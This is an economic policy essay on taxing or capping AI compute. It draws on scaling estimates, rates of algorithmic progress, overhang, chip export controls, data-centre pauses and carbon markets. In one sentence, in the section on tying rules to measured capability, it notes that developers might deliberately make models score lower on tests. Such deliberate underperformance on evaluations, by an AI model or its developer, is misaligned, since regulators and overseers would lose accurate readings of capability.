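Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025. Holding release date and developer constant, they found that ten times as much training compute would lift a score of 50% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to about 69%. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance, because the largest training runs grew nearly 5,000-fold. Across the whole sample,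 compute explained only 32% of the differences in performance, and models from the same developer could differ 40-fold in performance per operation. Compute is therefore a good guide to what the largest models can do, but a poor one for any individual smaller model.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of 38 benchmarks on a single scale and related capability C to training compute F:

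C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much capability increases with scale, with a central estimate of 0.168, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and roughly 0.3 units of that would have occurred without any increase in training compute. This estimate gives algorithms a much larger role than Mertens and colleagues do. The difference may be partly due to timing, because the best model in their data is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-5 followed a few months later and scored 0.56 units higher, although OpenAI used less compute to train it, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. By the formula, the same gain from scale alone would have required about 28 times as much compute.

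Weitzman's comparison depends on how fast harm rises with compute, which these curves do not establish. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' measure, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points if the elasticity of 6.5 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is right. If each point added the same harm, each doubling of compute would too, so marginal harm, the harm from one more operation, would keep falling. If harm doubled with every 4.5 points, it would grow in proportion to compute and marginal harm would be flat, which favours a tax. The usual case for a quota requires marginal harm to rise, which happens only if harm doubles in fewer than 4.5 points or jumps at a threshold.

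Another possible yardstick is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that doubling training compute lengthens these tasks by about 54%. If harm were proportional to task length, marginal harm would fall slightly as compute grows. But nobody has shown that harm follows either scale, and researchers disagree about whether compute is a usable proxy. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), regulators can measure training compute reliably but it may track risk poorly, while usage statistics may track risk well but are hard to collect.

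### How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new model designs in small experiments. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates from those results a rate of 2.2-fold a year for models trained with about 10^23 operations. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. The Epoch AI essay's own guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance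 that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

Much of the spread arises because the effects of scale are hard to separate from those of algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained consistently at several sizes. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and an estimated efficiency gain of fourfold a year. The Llama 3.1 family gives a k of 0.12, so more of the observed progress is attributed to algorithms and the estimate rises to twentyfold a year.

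The highest figures are for catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some earlier model had already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the forum version objects that wasteful models such as Grok 3 drive the result, because almost any later model would look efficient beside them. The objection is fair for estimating how fast the frontier moves under a cap. But catch-up progress, wasteful models included, is the right measure for judging how soon a small group could reproduce today's most dangerous model.

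A cap on the size of training runs might slow algorithmic progress. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to this change. If most gains appear only at large scale, a cap would prevent many of them. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so applying the result to frontier models means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger scale.

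All these estimates come from years in which developers' research compute was growing quickly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that growth in task length is proportional to growth in a developer's compute, so halving the growth of compute would halve the pace of progress. Under that assumption, a permanent freeze on compute would eventually stop progress, whereas if efficiency is assumed to triple every year, it would keep improving despite the freeze. Nobody has observed a frontier developer working for years with frozen research compute, so the available data don't show which assumption is correct.

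### Compute outside the final training run

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of models it released. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

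Developers can also add capability after training. Reasoning models, for example, use more compute on each request to work through a problem before answering. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, the frontier of the capabilities index has advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that rules based on training compute miss capability gained this way, and suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and compute at the time of use. If the weights were equal, a developer could make up for a training run a tenth of the size by using ten times as much compute on each answer. The weights are unknown and probably differ between tasks.

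Counting operations can also understate growth in the number of AI agents that chips can run. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because agents also depend on memory and the connections between chips. If that difference persisted, a fixed number of operations would support 77% more agent work each year.

Training on another model's outputs, or distillation, further weakens the link between compute and danger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, though probably not tenfold. The reduction can be far larger for a narrow skill. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model, the compute needed to reach a given score on a mathematics test fell by several orders of magnitude.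 However, very small distilled models lose much of the original's ability. One with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29% of a set of competition problems, compared with 80% for R1.

Distillation helps developers catch up with the model they copy but not overtake it, so a limit on frontier compute can still delay the first dangerous model. The limit does less to stop the danger from spreading afterwards, especially if the harm requires only one narrow skill. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026.

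### How fixed rules age

If efficiency triples each year, a fixed cap allows three times as much effective compute after one year and nine times as much after two. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the cap allows 36 times as much after two years, and at tenfold a year it allows 100 times as much.

A fixed tax per operation can age better or worse than this. When each operation achieves A times as much, the price of effective compute falls by the same factor. If developers' demand for effective compute has a constant elasticity ε, they will use A^ε times as much of it, and A^(ε − 1) times as many operations. The table assumes that efficiency triples each year and that nothing else changes.

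| Rule left unchanged for two years | Operations used | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap that still binds | Same as before | 9 times |
| Fixed tax, elasticity of 0.5 | One-third | 3 times |
| Fixed tax, elasticity of 1 | Same as before | 9 times |
| Fixed tax, elasticity of 2 | 9 times | 81 times |

The tax reduces compute use more when the elasticity is low, because developers soon have as much capability as they can profitably use and each further operation is worth less to them. When the elasticity is high, better algorithms make every operation more valuable, so developers pay the tax and buy more compute.

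Growing demand weakens the tax but not the cap. Suppose developers' willingness to pay for any given amount of effective compute doubles each year. At an elasticity of 1, effective compute after two years would be 36 times its starting level under the tax, but still 9 times under the cap. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, as in the earlier delay example.

If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, a regulator would have to divide the cap by three every year to hold effective compute steady. To let effective compute double each year, the regulator would cut the cap by a third annually. Either rule requires an estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. If the regulator assumes threefold and the true rate is sixfold, effective compute will be four times the intended level after two years.

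Setting a tax requires more information than setting a quota. To hold effective compute steady, the full price of an operation, including the tax, must rise in proportion to both efficiency and developers' willingness to pay, whatever the elasticity of demand. If efficiency triples and willingness to pay doubles each year, the total price of a chip-hour that now costs $2 plus a $2 tax would have to rise to $24 after one year and $144 after two, assuming the same chip. The regulator would also have to adjust the tax for changes in the market price.

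Tying either rule to measured capability would avoid some of this guesswork. The regulator could cut the cap or raise the tax whenever the best models gained more than planned on an index like Epoch's. Developers might then deliberately make their models score lower on the tests. A single correction would also affect developers unequally. Mertens and colleagues find that, among smaller models, some developers get up to 61 times as much from each operation as others.

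### Why an operation is not like a tonne of carbon

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. Permit trading suits AI less well than carbon, felipecalerof argues, because a computing operation in a frontier laboratory's research is not equivalent to one at a start-up. The harm also depends on whether the operation is used to train a stronger model, test an existing one for dangerous behaviour or forecast the weather.

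A single tax rate on all compute charges too little for dangerous work and too much for harmless work. Suppose frontier research and ordinary computing each have a marginal value of 10 − Q dollars per chip-hour, where Q is the amount of that use in billions of chip-hours. Each frontier chip-hour does $8 of expected harm, and each ordinary one does none. The ideal is 2 billion chip-hours of frontier research and 10 billion of ordinary computing, for a net benefit of $52 billion. The best single tax, $4 per chip-hour, leads to 6 billion chip-hours of each, three times the ideal amount of frontier research, and a net benefit of $36 billion. Freely tradable permits for 12 billion chip-hours give the same result.

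If a discovery adds $6 to both the value and the harm of a frontier chip-hour, the ideal amount of frontier research is still 2 units. Under the $4 tax, frontier research doubles from 6 units to 12. Under the permit scheme, frontier developers buy permits from ordinary users and go from 6 units to 9, so the danger grows even though total compute stays the same. felipecalerof notes that moving compute to the highest bidders is no longer an advantage if they are also the most dangerous.

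A separate cap of 2 units on frontier research would prevent the shift. The government could let developers sell unused frontier permits to ordinary users but forbid sales in the other direction. A tax could likewise be higher for frontier research. Both remedies bring back the problem of distinguishing frontier research from ordinary use, and neither accounts for differences in danger among frontier developers.

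### All compute, research compute or single runs

If a developer uses half of its compute for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, and a tenth of that for final training runs, a limit on single runs covers about 5% of its compute.

| Compute under the rule | Effect on algorithmic progress | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | Slows it only if developers cut research | Computing abroad |
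| Research compute | Slows it directly | Booking research as customer service |
| Single training runs | Slows mainly methods that need large scale | More research on efficiency; distillation; more computation per answer |

A rule on all compute is the hardest to evade by relabelling, but it also falls on harmless uses. Developers racing each other may cut the compute they use to serve customers and leave research untouched. Taxing only customer use has the same drawback to a greater degree. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour a tax on tokens partly because it would spare AI development, but their aim is to offset lost jobs and revenue. They also acknowledge that the number of tokens in the same sentence varies with the language and with how a model splits text.

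Research compute is closer to the source of the danger because developers use it for the experiments that make later models more efficient. Limiting it restricts those experiments, so the cap should stay effective for longer. The evidence for this effect is indirect. Epoch AI notes that compute-rich companies produced many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, and that experiments take up most of the research compute even at developers far behind the frontier. Talent and data may also help explain why compute-rich companies produced so many of these innovations.

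A limit on research also has practical weaknesses. Experiments are spread over thousands of jobs, and some uses of compute, such as generating synthetic data, are hard to classify. felipecalerof adds that a company could split itself into several entities, and that equal caps would restrain only the leading companies while the others caught up.

A very large training run is much easier to recognise. Limiting single runs also works sooner, because it stops a developer from putting all its permitted research compute into one model. But it leaves developers free to spend the other nine-tenths of their research compute on doing more with smaller runs, so it works better alongside a limit on research than in place of one.

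### The overhang argument

Opponents of temporary caps worry about an overhang, because chips and algorithms keep improving while a cap holds. When the government lifts the cap, a developer can buy a much larger training run for the same money and get more from each operation. Investors may also offer more money because the expected return has risen. Capability then rises faster from that level than it would have without the cap.

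Suppose a cap freezes the size of training runs for a year in which it would otherwise have grown fivefold. Lifting the cap allows a fivefold increase at once, worth about 10 points on the capabilities index, or nine months of recent progress. After a two-year freeze, the increase is 25-fold, worth about 18 months. Under felipecalerof's account, capability still does not quite reach the level it would have had without the limit. The harm comes from the timing, because if the jump carries developers through the range where tests and safety research are most useful, they may spend less time in that range than they would have without the limit.

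Ending a limit on compute can cause a jump within the dangerous range only if the limit ends before developers pass through that range and they reach it soon afterward, before the faster growth dies down. Suppliers must also have kept building and improving chips while the limit was in force. A longer or stricter limit makes the jump larger.

The simplest reply is to keep the limit in place throughout the dangerous range and raise it slowly. Developers then spend more time at each level, and a later jump does little damage if people have prepared well enough. Another reply is that a long limit reduces demand for chips. Manufacturers learn by producing and save money by producing at scale, so lower sales would slow hardware progress and shrink the overhang. A six-month pause is unlikely to have much of this effect because factories would already be under construction. Where chips are scarce,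 developers may also lack the spare capacity for a sudden jump.

An overhang causes problems even if nobody releases it. As chips and algorithms improve, reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it, and a developer gains more by breaking the rule. felipecalerof's growth curves are illustrations, not measurements. In Gan's simulations, by contrast, the faster progress that follows an early pause lowers the risk.

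### Whether a tax or a cap builds the larger overhang

felipecalerof calls a tax a release valve, because developers pay it and expand as compute becomes more valuable to them. His claim holds for a tax and a cap that stay fixed. The table shows how much larger frontier compute would be without each rule, if unrestricted compute grows fivefold a year and the tax keeps use at half the unrestricted level.

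| Rule | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax that halves use | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Cap that doubles each year | 2.5 times | 6.25 times | 15.6 times |
| Frozen cap | 5 times | 25 times | 125 times |

The tax creates a smaller overhang because it holds back less compute. If the regulator raised the tax fast enough to keep compute on the same path as the frozen cap, the overhang would be just as large. A government therefore can't use a tax to get a smaller overhang with the same restraint.

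How chip suppliers respond while a policy is in force could still matter. A tax on all chips discourages new factories, so less unused capacity builds up. A cap on single training runs lets companies buy chips for other purposes, then use them for one huge run when the cap ends. A cap on installed chips could prevent this buildup as well as a tax could, but algorithms would continue to improve under either policy.

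A government can also lift a cap gradually. If unrestricted compute grows fivefold a year, a two-year freeze leaves a 25-fold gap. A cap that then rose tenfold a year would take more than four and a half years to close that gap, because unrestricted compute would keep growing. If a government instead ended a tax abruptly after the same two years, compute would only double.

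## The record of export limits, data-centre limits and carbon markets

No government has yet taxed or capped compute to prevent an AI catastrophe. But governments have limited and taxed exports of AI chips, rationed data-centre capacity, attached legal duties to a compute threshold and put a price on carbon. They adopted these rules for other reasons, from keeping ahead of China to saving electricity, but the results are still useful evidence of how companies and foreign governments respond to a price or limit on something they badly want.

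### Country caps that never took effect

The closest thing to an international compute quota so far was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Close allies of the United States could buy advanced chips almost freely, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy none. Every other country faced a cap, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap allowed roughly 50,000 of them. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its cap by aligning its export controls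 and security policies with those of the United States.

The aim was to keep the largest chip clusters and the most advanced models from rivals while still selling American technology abroad. The caps did not apply to data centres in the United States, so they would not have slowed the leading developers there even with perfect enforcement.

A country's cap applied only to chips for companies without official approval, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs US export controls. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, says that one approved company could obtain more than six times its country's entire cap. It calls the system rationing and warns that the remaining importers would race for the available quota. Under such a system, a company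 that applies early gets the chips even if a later applicant values them more. Slower chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count towards the cap, so buyers could have used them to get around it.

The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal two days before companies would have had to comply on 15 May 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the formal repeal came only in November 2026, in a new rule that describes the old one as never enforced. Nobody can therefore measure how the caps would have affected chip purchases. The episode does show how easily a new administration can drop a limit that rests on an agency's rule, and it could drop a tax that rested on one just as easily.

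### A revenue share with no revenue

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier export limits. In April 2025, the US government began requiring export licences for it too. Chinese customers had stockpiled H20s before the restriction, according to Reuters reporting cited by TrendForce. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of them that quarter, was unable to ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, according to Computer Weekly. Developers who saw a compute quota coming would probably stockpile chips too. If the quota applied only to new chips, or gave out permits in proportion to the chips developers already had, stockpiling would undo part of its effect.

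The US government granted Nvidia export licences in August 2025 and told the company that it expected 15% of the revenue. The purpose was commercial, and officials such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the deal as a model for other companies selling sensitive technology to China. But Nvidia's finance chief said that month that no regulation required the payment (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia warned investors that a request for a share of its revenue could lead to litigation.

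The charge had raised no money by then. Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall* quotes a filing from that month in which Nvidia said it had not shipped any H20s under the new licences. The Chinese government had told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips because of security concerns, and The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that about 700,000 H20s were left idle. The case provides no evidence of how buyers respond to a 15% charge, because their government had already stopped them from buying.

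### A levy and a volume limit on the H200

In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200 chip in return for 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to a think-tank estimate in Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. Officials saw the offer as a compromise between selling China the newest chips and selling it none. They thought selling none would help the Chinese chip maker Huawei.

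The result was a mixed rule, with a tax and a quantity limit on the same chips. The tax targets exports but takes the form of an import duty, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The White House imposed it in January 2026 through a presidential proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), importers owe the duty when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for laboratory tests that the export rule requires. They cannot reclaim it when the chips leave again, according to Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026).

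American AI developers are largely exempt from the duty. It applies to a narrow set of chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional Tariff Imposed on Imports of Some Semiconductors* lists use in US data centres among the exemptions. As a safety measure, the duty would exempt the wrong chips, because most frontier training takes place in the United States.

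The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the quantity limit. Officials now decide case by case whether to license sales to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They previously refused these licences by default. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If a million H200s had been shipped for American use, for example, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.

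The stated aim of these conditions is to keep China from overtaking the United States in computing capabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Such a limit preserves the American lead but doesn't limit the total number of chips sold, since every two chips sold in the United States allow one more to be sold in China.

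### What happened to the H200s

China's own import restrictions, rather than the duty or the 50% limit, seem to have determined how many H200s reached China. In December 2025, Nvidia planned first shipments of 40,000 to 80,000 chips from stock, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), and Chinese officials were considering whether to make buyers take a set ratio of domestic chips with each order. The later figures in the table come from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which relies on unnamed sources and an earlier report in the Information.

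| H200 chips | Number |
|---|---|
| First shipments that Nvidia planned in December 2025 | 40,000 to 80,000 |
| Total that China might approve, as reported in July 2026 | Possibly under 200,000 |
| Obtained by each of several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 |

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the figure covers the H200 and other chips of the same generation, and that Nvidia has not explained the halt. Even if the 25% duty applied to all of these sales, it would have raised only about $600 million.

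Meanwhile, a server with eight H200s was on offer in China's unofficial market for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October, roughly three times its price a year earlier. As in the earlier example of a fixed supply of chips, a 25% duty would mostly take a share of the scarcity rent, and here much of that rent probably went to intermediaries. The price rise can't be used to estimate how strongly buyers respond to price, because supply was changing too. The starting price was also unusual, because the United States still barred H200 sales to China then and any chips there had arrived by irregular routes.

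Buyers also switched to products outside the limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is nearly 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed chips in the quarter before it stopped shipping them. A tax or quota on only the best chips would also push developers toward less powerful ones. They would lose some efficiency but could still assemble a lot of compute.

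### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smuggling clearly happens, but its scale is uncertain. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes operations that smuggle advanced chips into China. In a later report for the same organisation, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. Asking prices are further evidence of a market, though they don't show how large it is. By October 2026, servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, were on offer there for more than 20 million yuan each.

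The controls restricted where chips could be sent, so Chinese companies could also get around them legally by renting chips in other countries. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance as a top customer of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US government had previously advised that its export rules did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

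The November 2026 rule that repealed the country caps also addresses this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, about the power of 750 H100s (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). At a sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 750 H100s would take almost 13 months to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, so the threshold is low enough to affect serious training.

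To control computing time instead of chips, the rule requires suppliers to find out who a foreign data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. An operator that already serves Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers also need licences for five countries where the US government sees a high risk that chips will be passed on: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt there if they report the quantity, TPP and destination of the chips each month. A tax or quota on compute would need similar records.

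There are at least two ways around the new threshold. It applies to one data centre or to several that share work, so a customer could try to rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected ones. It also excludes commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people are shown, and companies might label other work as recommender systems. It is too early to know how much either will matter.

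### Pauses on new data centres

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were using a growing share of the country's electricity, about 7% by 2020. It ended the pause in 2022 and invited companies to apply for a limited amount of new capacity. In 2023, officials chose four of more than 20 applications and allocated about 80 megawatts in total. The winners were Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance. Officials chose them for their energy efficiency and expected contribution to the economy, rather than for how much they would pay. In 2024, the government announced plans for at least another 300 megawatts.

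Unlike an auction, this method lets officials favour applicants that serve the purpose of the limit. A government rationing compute could favour developers with good safety practices, which would reduce the danger of careful developers selling permits to reckless ones. But the winners keep the scarcity rent, and the government learns little about what the capacity is worth. Officials must also be able to judge the applications, which is much easier for energy efficiency than for safety.

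Much of the construction took place across the border in Malaysia. Patel estimated in January 2025 that the country had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the previous few years, nearly 40 times what Singapore had allocated in 2023. Some of it was in the state of Johor, within sight of Singapore. The pause explains only part of this growth. Land and power are cheaper in Malaysia, and Patel attributed much of the demand to Chinese companies that wanted access to American chips. The relocation did not undermine Singapore's purpose, because the electricity came from elsewhere. The same relocation would defeat a limit on catastrophic risk, since a dangerous model trained in Johor is as dangerous to Singapore as one trained at home.

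Texas also paused grid approvals, in August 2026. The pause offers no evidence yet on relocation, because large data centres take a year or more to build and any that companies moved to other states in response would not be running yet. Data centres that already had a connection could continue as before, so a pause on new connections limits future growth without reducing the compute in use, and it protects established developers from newcomers.

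### Duties that begin at a threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold is meant to identify models that need these measures, not to limit compute use. But it also affects the cost of compute, because all the duties apply as soon as training passes the threshold.

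If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a run at the threshold of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. If the duties add $5 million per model, a developer planning a run 10% above the threshold would spend $1.4 million on the extra compute and $5 million on the duties, so it would probably make the run slightly smaller. A developer planning a run of 10^26 operations would have to cut it by nine-tenths to avoid the duties, so it would go ahead. Economists call a sudden jump in cost like this a notch. It strongly affects developers just above the threshold but has almost no effect on those far beyond it, who matter most for catastrophic risk.

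No developer is publicly known to have kept a model below 10^25 operations to avoid the EU AI Act. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above that threshold, but most came out before the duties began to apply in August 2025, so they are weak evidence that developers don't mind crossing it. Avoidance would also be hard to detect, because developers rarely publish their training compute and a smaller run may have other causes, such as a shortage of chips or a better algorithm.

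Other thresholds provide better evidence. Many French labour regulations begin at 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. Nvidia responded similarly to the US export rules of October 2022, which covered chips that met a speed threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. It soon offered China the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data rate cut from 600 to 400. The government tightened the rules a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply. If a tax or a cap on training runs began at a fixed number of operations, developers planning runs near that number would probably do something similar, and the regulator would have to keep revising the definition.

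### Europe's carbon market

Carbon markets have a much longer record than any rule on chips. The EU opened its Emissions Trading System in 2005 to cut greenhouse gases from power plants and factories at the lowest cost. National governments gave most of the permits away and decided how many to issue before anyone had reliable emissions data for each plant. The first verified figures, in the spring of 2006, showed that companies had received more permits than they needed. Within weeks, the price fell by more than half from around €30 a ton. Companies could not save these permits for the next phase, so the permits were almost worthless by the end of 2007.

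The price of EU carbon permits fell again after the financial crisis, when factories produced less and companies could also use cheap credits from projects abroad. By 2013 there were about 2 billion surplus permits and the price was around €5. The EU first postponed the sale of 900 million permits. In 2019 it introduced the Market Stability Reserve, which holds back permits from auctions whenever the surplus is above a set level. The price rose to about €100 in early 2023.

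The low prices were a failure for climate policy because they gave companies little reason to invest in cleaner equipment. They would be less of a problem under a compute cap. If the cap is at a safe level and the permit price falls to zero, developers want less compute than the cap allows. The cause of the permit surplus is a greater concern. Companies had a strong incentive to exaggerate how much they would emit, and AI developers would have the same incentive to exaggerate their need for chips. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a year or two of verified reports before setting the cap, but it would then have to stop developers from expanding during those years to claim more permits.

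Once the scheme was established, it cut emissions from the French manufacturers it covered by 14% to 16%, according to *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* by Colmer, Martin and colleagues. The paper compared them with manufacturers outside the scheme and found no sign that production had moved to firms or countries outside it. But manufacturers received many free permits, and factories are expensive to move. A developer that rents its chips can move a training run to another country much more easily, so this result is not very reassuring for compute.

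### Price floors and ceilings in North America

Some North American markets avoided a collapse like Europe's by setting a minimum price. California started its auctions in 2012 with a minimum of $10 a ton, which rises every year by 5% plus inflation. In May 2016, when companies had plenty of permits and the scheme's legal future was in doubt, buyers took only about a tenth of the current permits on offer. The price stayed near the minimum, and the unsold permits stayed off the market for a time, which tightened supply. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a market for power plants in the north-eastern states, also restrains high prices by selling extra permits from a reserve when the price reaches a trigger, as it did in 2014 and 2015.

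Theory suggests that such a combination does at least as well as a pure tax or a pure quota. In practice, the price may be at its floor or ceiling most of the time. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, 2019) estimated, from information available before California's carbon market opened, that the price there would very probably end up at one or the other. This was because future emissions were very uncertain and companies were likely to respond little to any politically acceptable price.

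The same seems likely for compute, where demand grows several-fold in a year and estimates of its response to price range from almost zero to slightly more than 1. Permit prices would then often reach the ceiling, where the scheme stops limiting the quantity. California can accept this because some extra carbon in one year does limited damage. A government that fears catastrophe above some threshold could make its reserve of extra permits finite, as RGGI does, so that the quantity always has a limit.

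### A carbon tax with measured effects

Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991 and raised it steeply from 2000. Andersson (2019), in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, compared Sweden's transport emissions with a weighted average of similar countries that had followed almost the same path before 1990. Sweden's emissions averaged almost 11% below that level up to 2005. The carbon tax accounted for about 6 percentage points of the difference, and the extension of value-added tax to fuel accounted for the rest.

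Drivers cut their fuel use about three times as much in response to the carbon tax as to an equal rise in the market price. One likely reason is that people expect a tax to last, so they consider it when they buy a car. The response to ordinary changes in the price of compute may therefore understate the response to a permanent tax. A developer might design its next data centre or model around a charge that it expected to pay for ten years.

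Still, a 6% reduction is very small compared with the growth of AI. If frontier compute grows fivefold each year, developers make up a 6% reduction in about two weeks. AI developers are also racing each other, unlike Swedish drivers, so a tax may deter them less. A tax with this small an effect can make a real difference to a problem that builds up over decades, but it would hardly delay a dangerous training run.

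### Market power in permit auctions

Evidence of companies manipulating carbon auctions is limited. In RGGI's auctions, no bidder or group of related bidders may buy more than 25% of the permits on offer. Potomac Economics, which monitors the market, has regularly reported no material evidence of anti-competitive conduct. Its reports are reassuring about auctions with dozens of bidders and independent monitoring, but they don't prove that bidders had no influence on prices, because a large buyer can hold back part of its demand without breaking any rule.

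There is more evidence of market power where governments gave permits away. *Market Power in Emission Permit Markets* (Hintermann, 2017) examines the first phase of the European carbon market, when electricity companies received most of their permits free. A large producer could gain by holding more permits than it needed, because a higher permit price raised the price of all the electricity it sold. Hintermann found that the largest producers' holdings were consistent with this strategy, which might help explain why permit prices were so high before they collapsed in 2006. The evidence is indirect, since companies might also have held spare permits as a precaution.

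An auction of frontier compute permits would have far fewer bidders. By Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, OpenAI used about 28% of the compute of the five developers covered, and Google DeepMind used about 26%. A purchase limit of 25% would therefore force both to shrink relative to their rivals, even if the total stayed the same. A limit of 40% would avoid this but would let three companies buy all the permits. Gan's simulations suggest that rules that keep more developers in the race may also make it faster.

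### From carbon to compute

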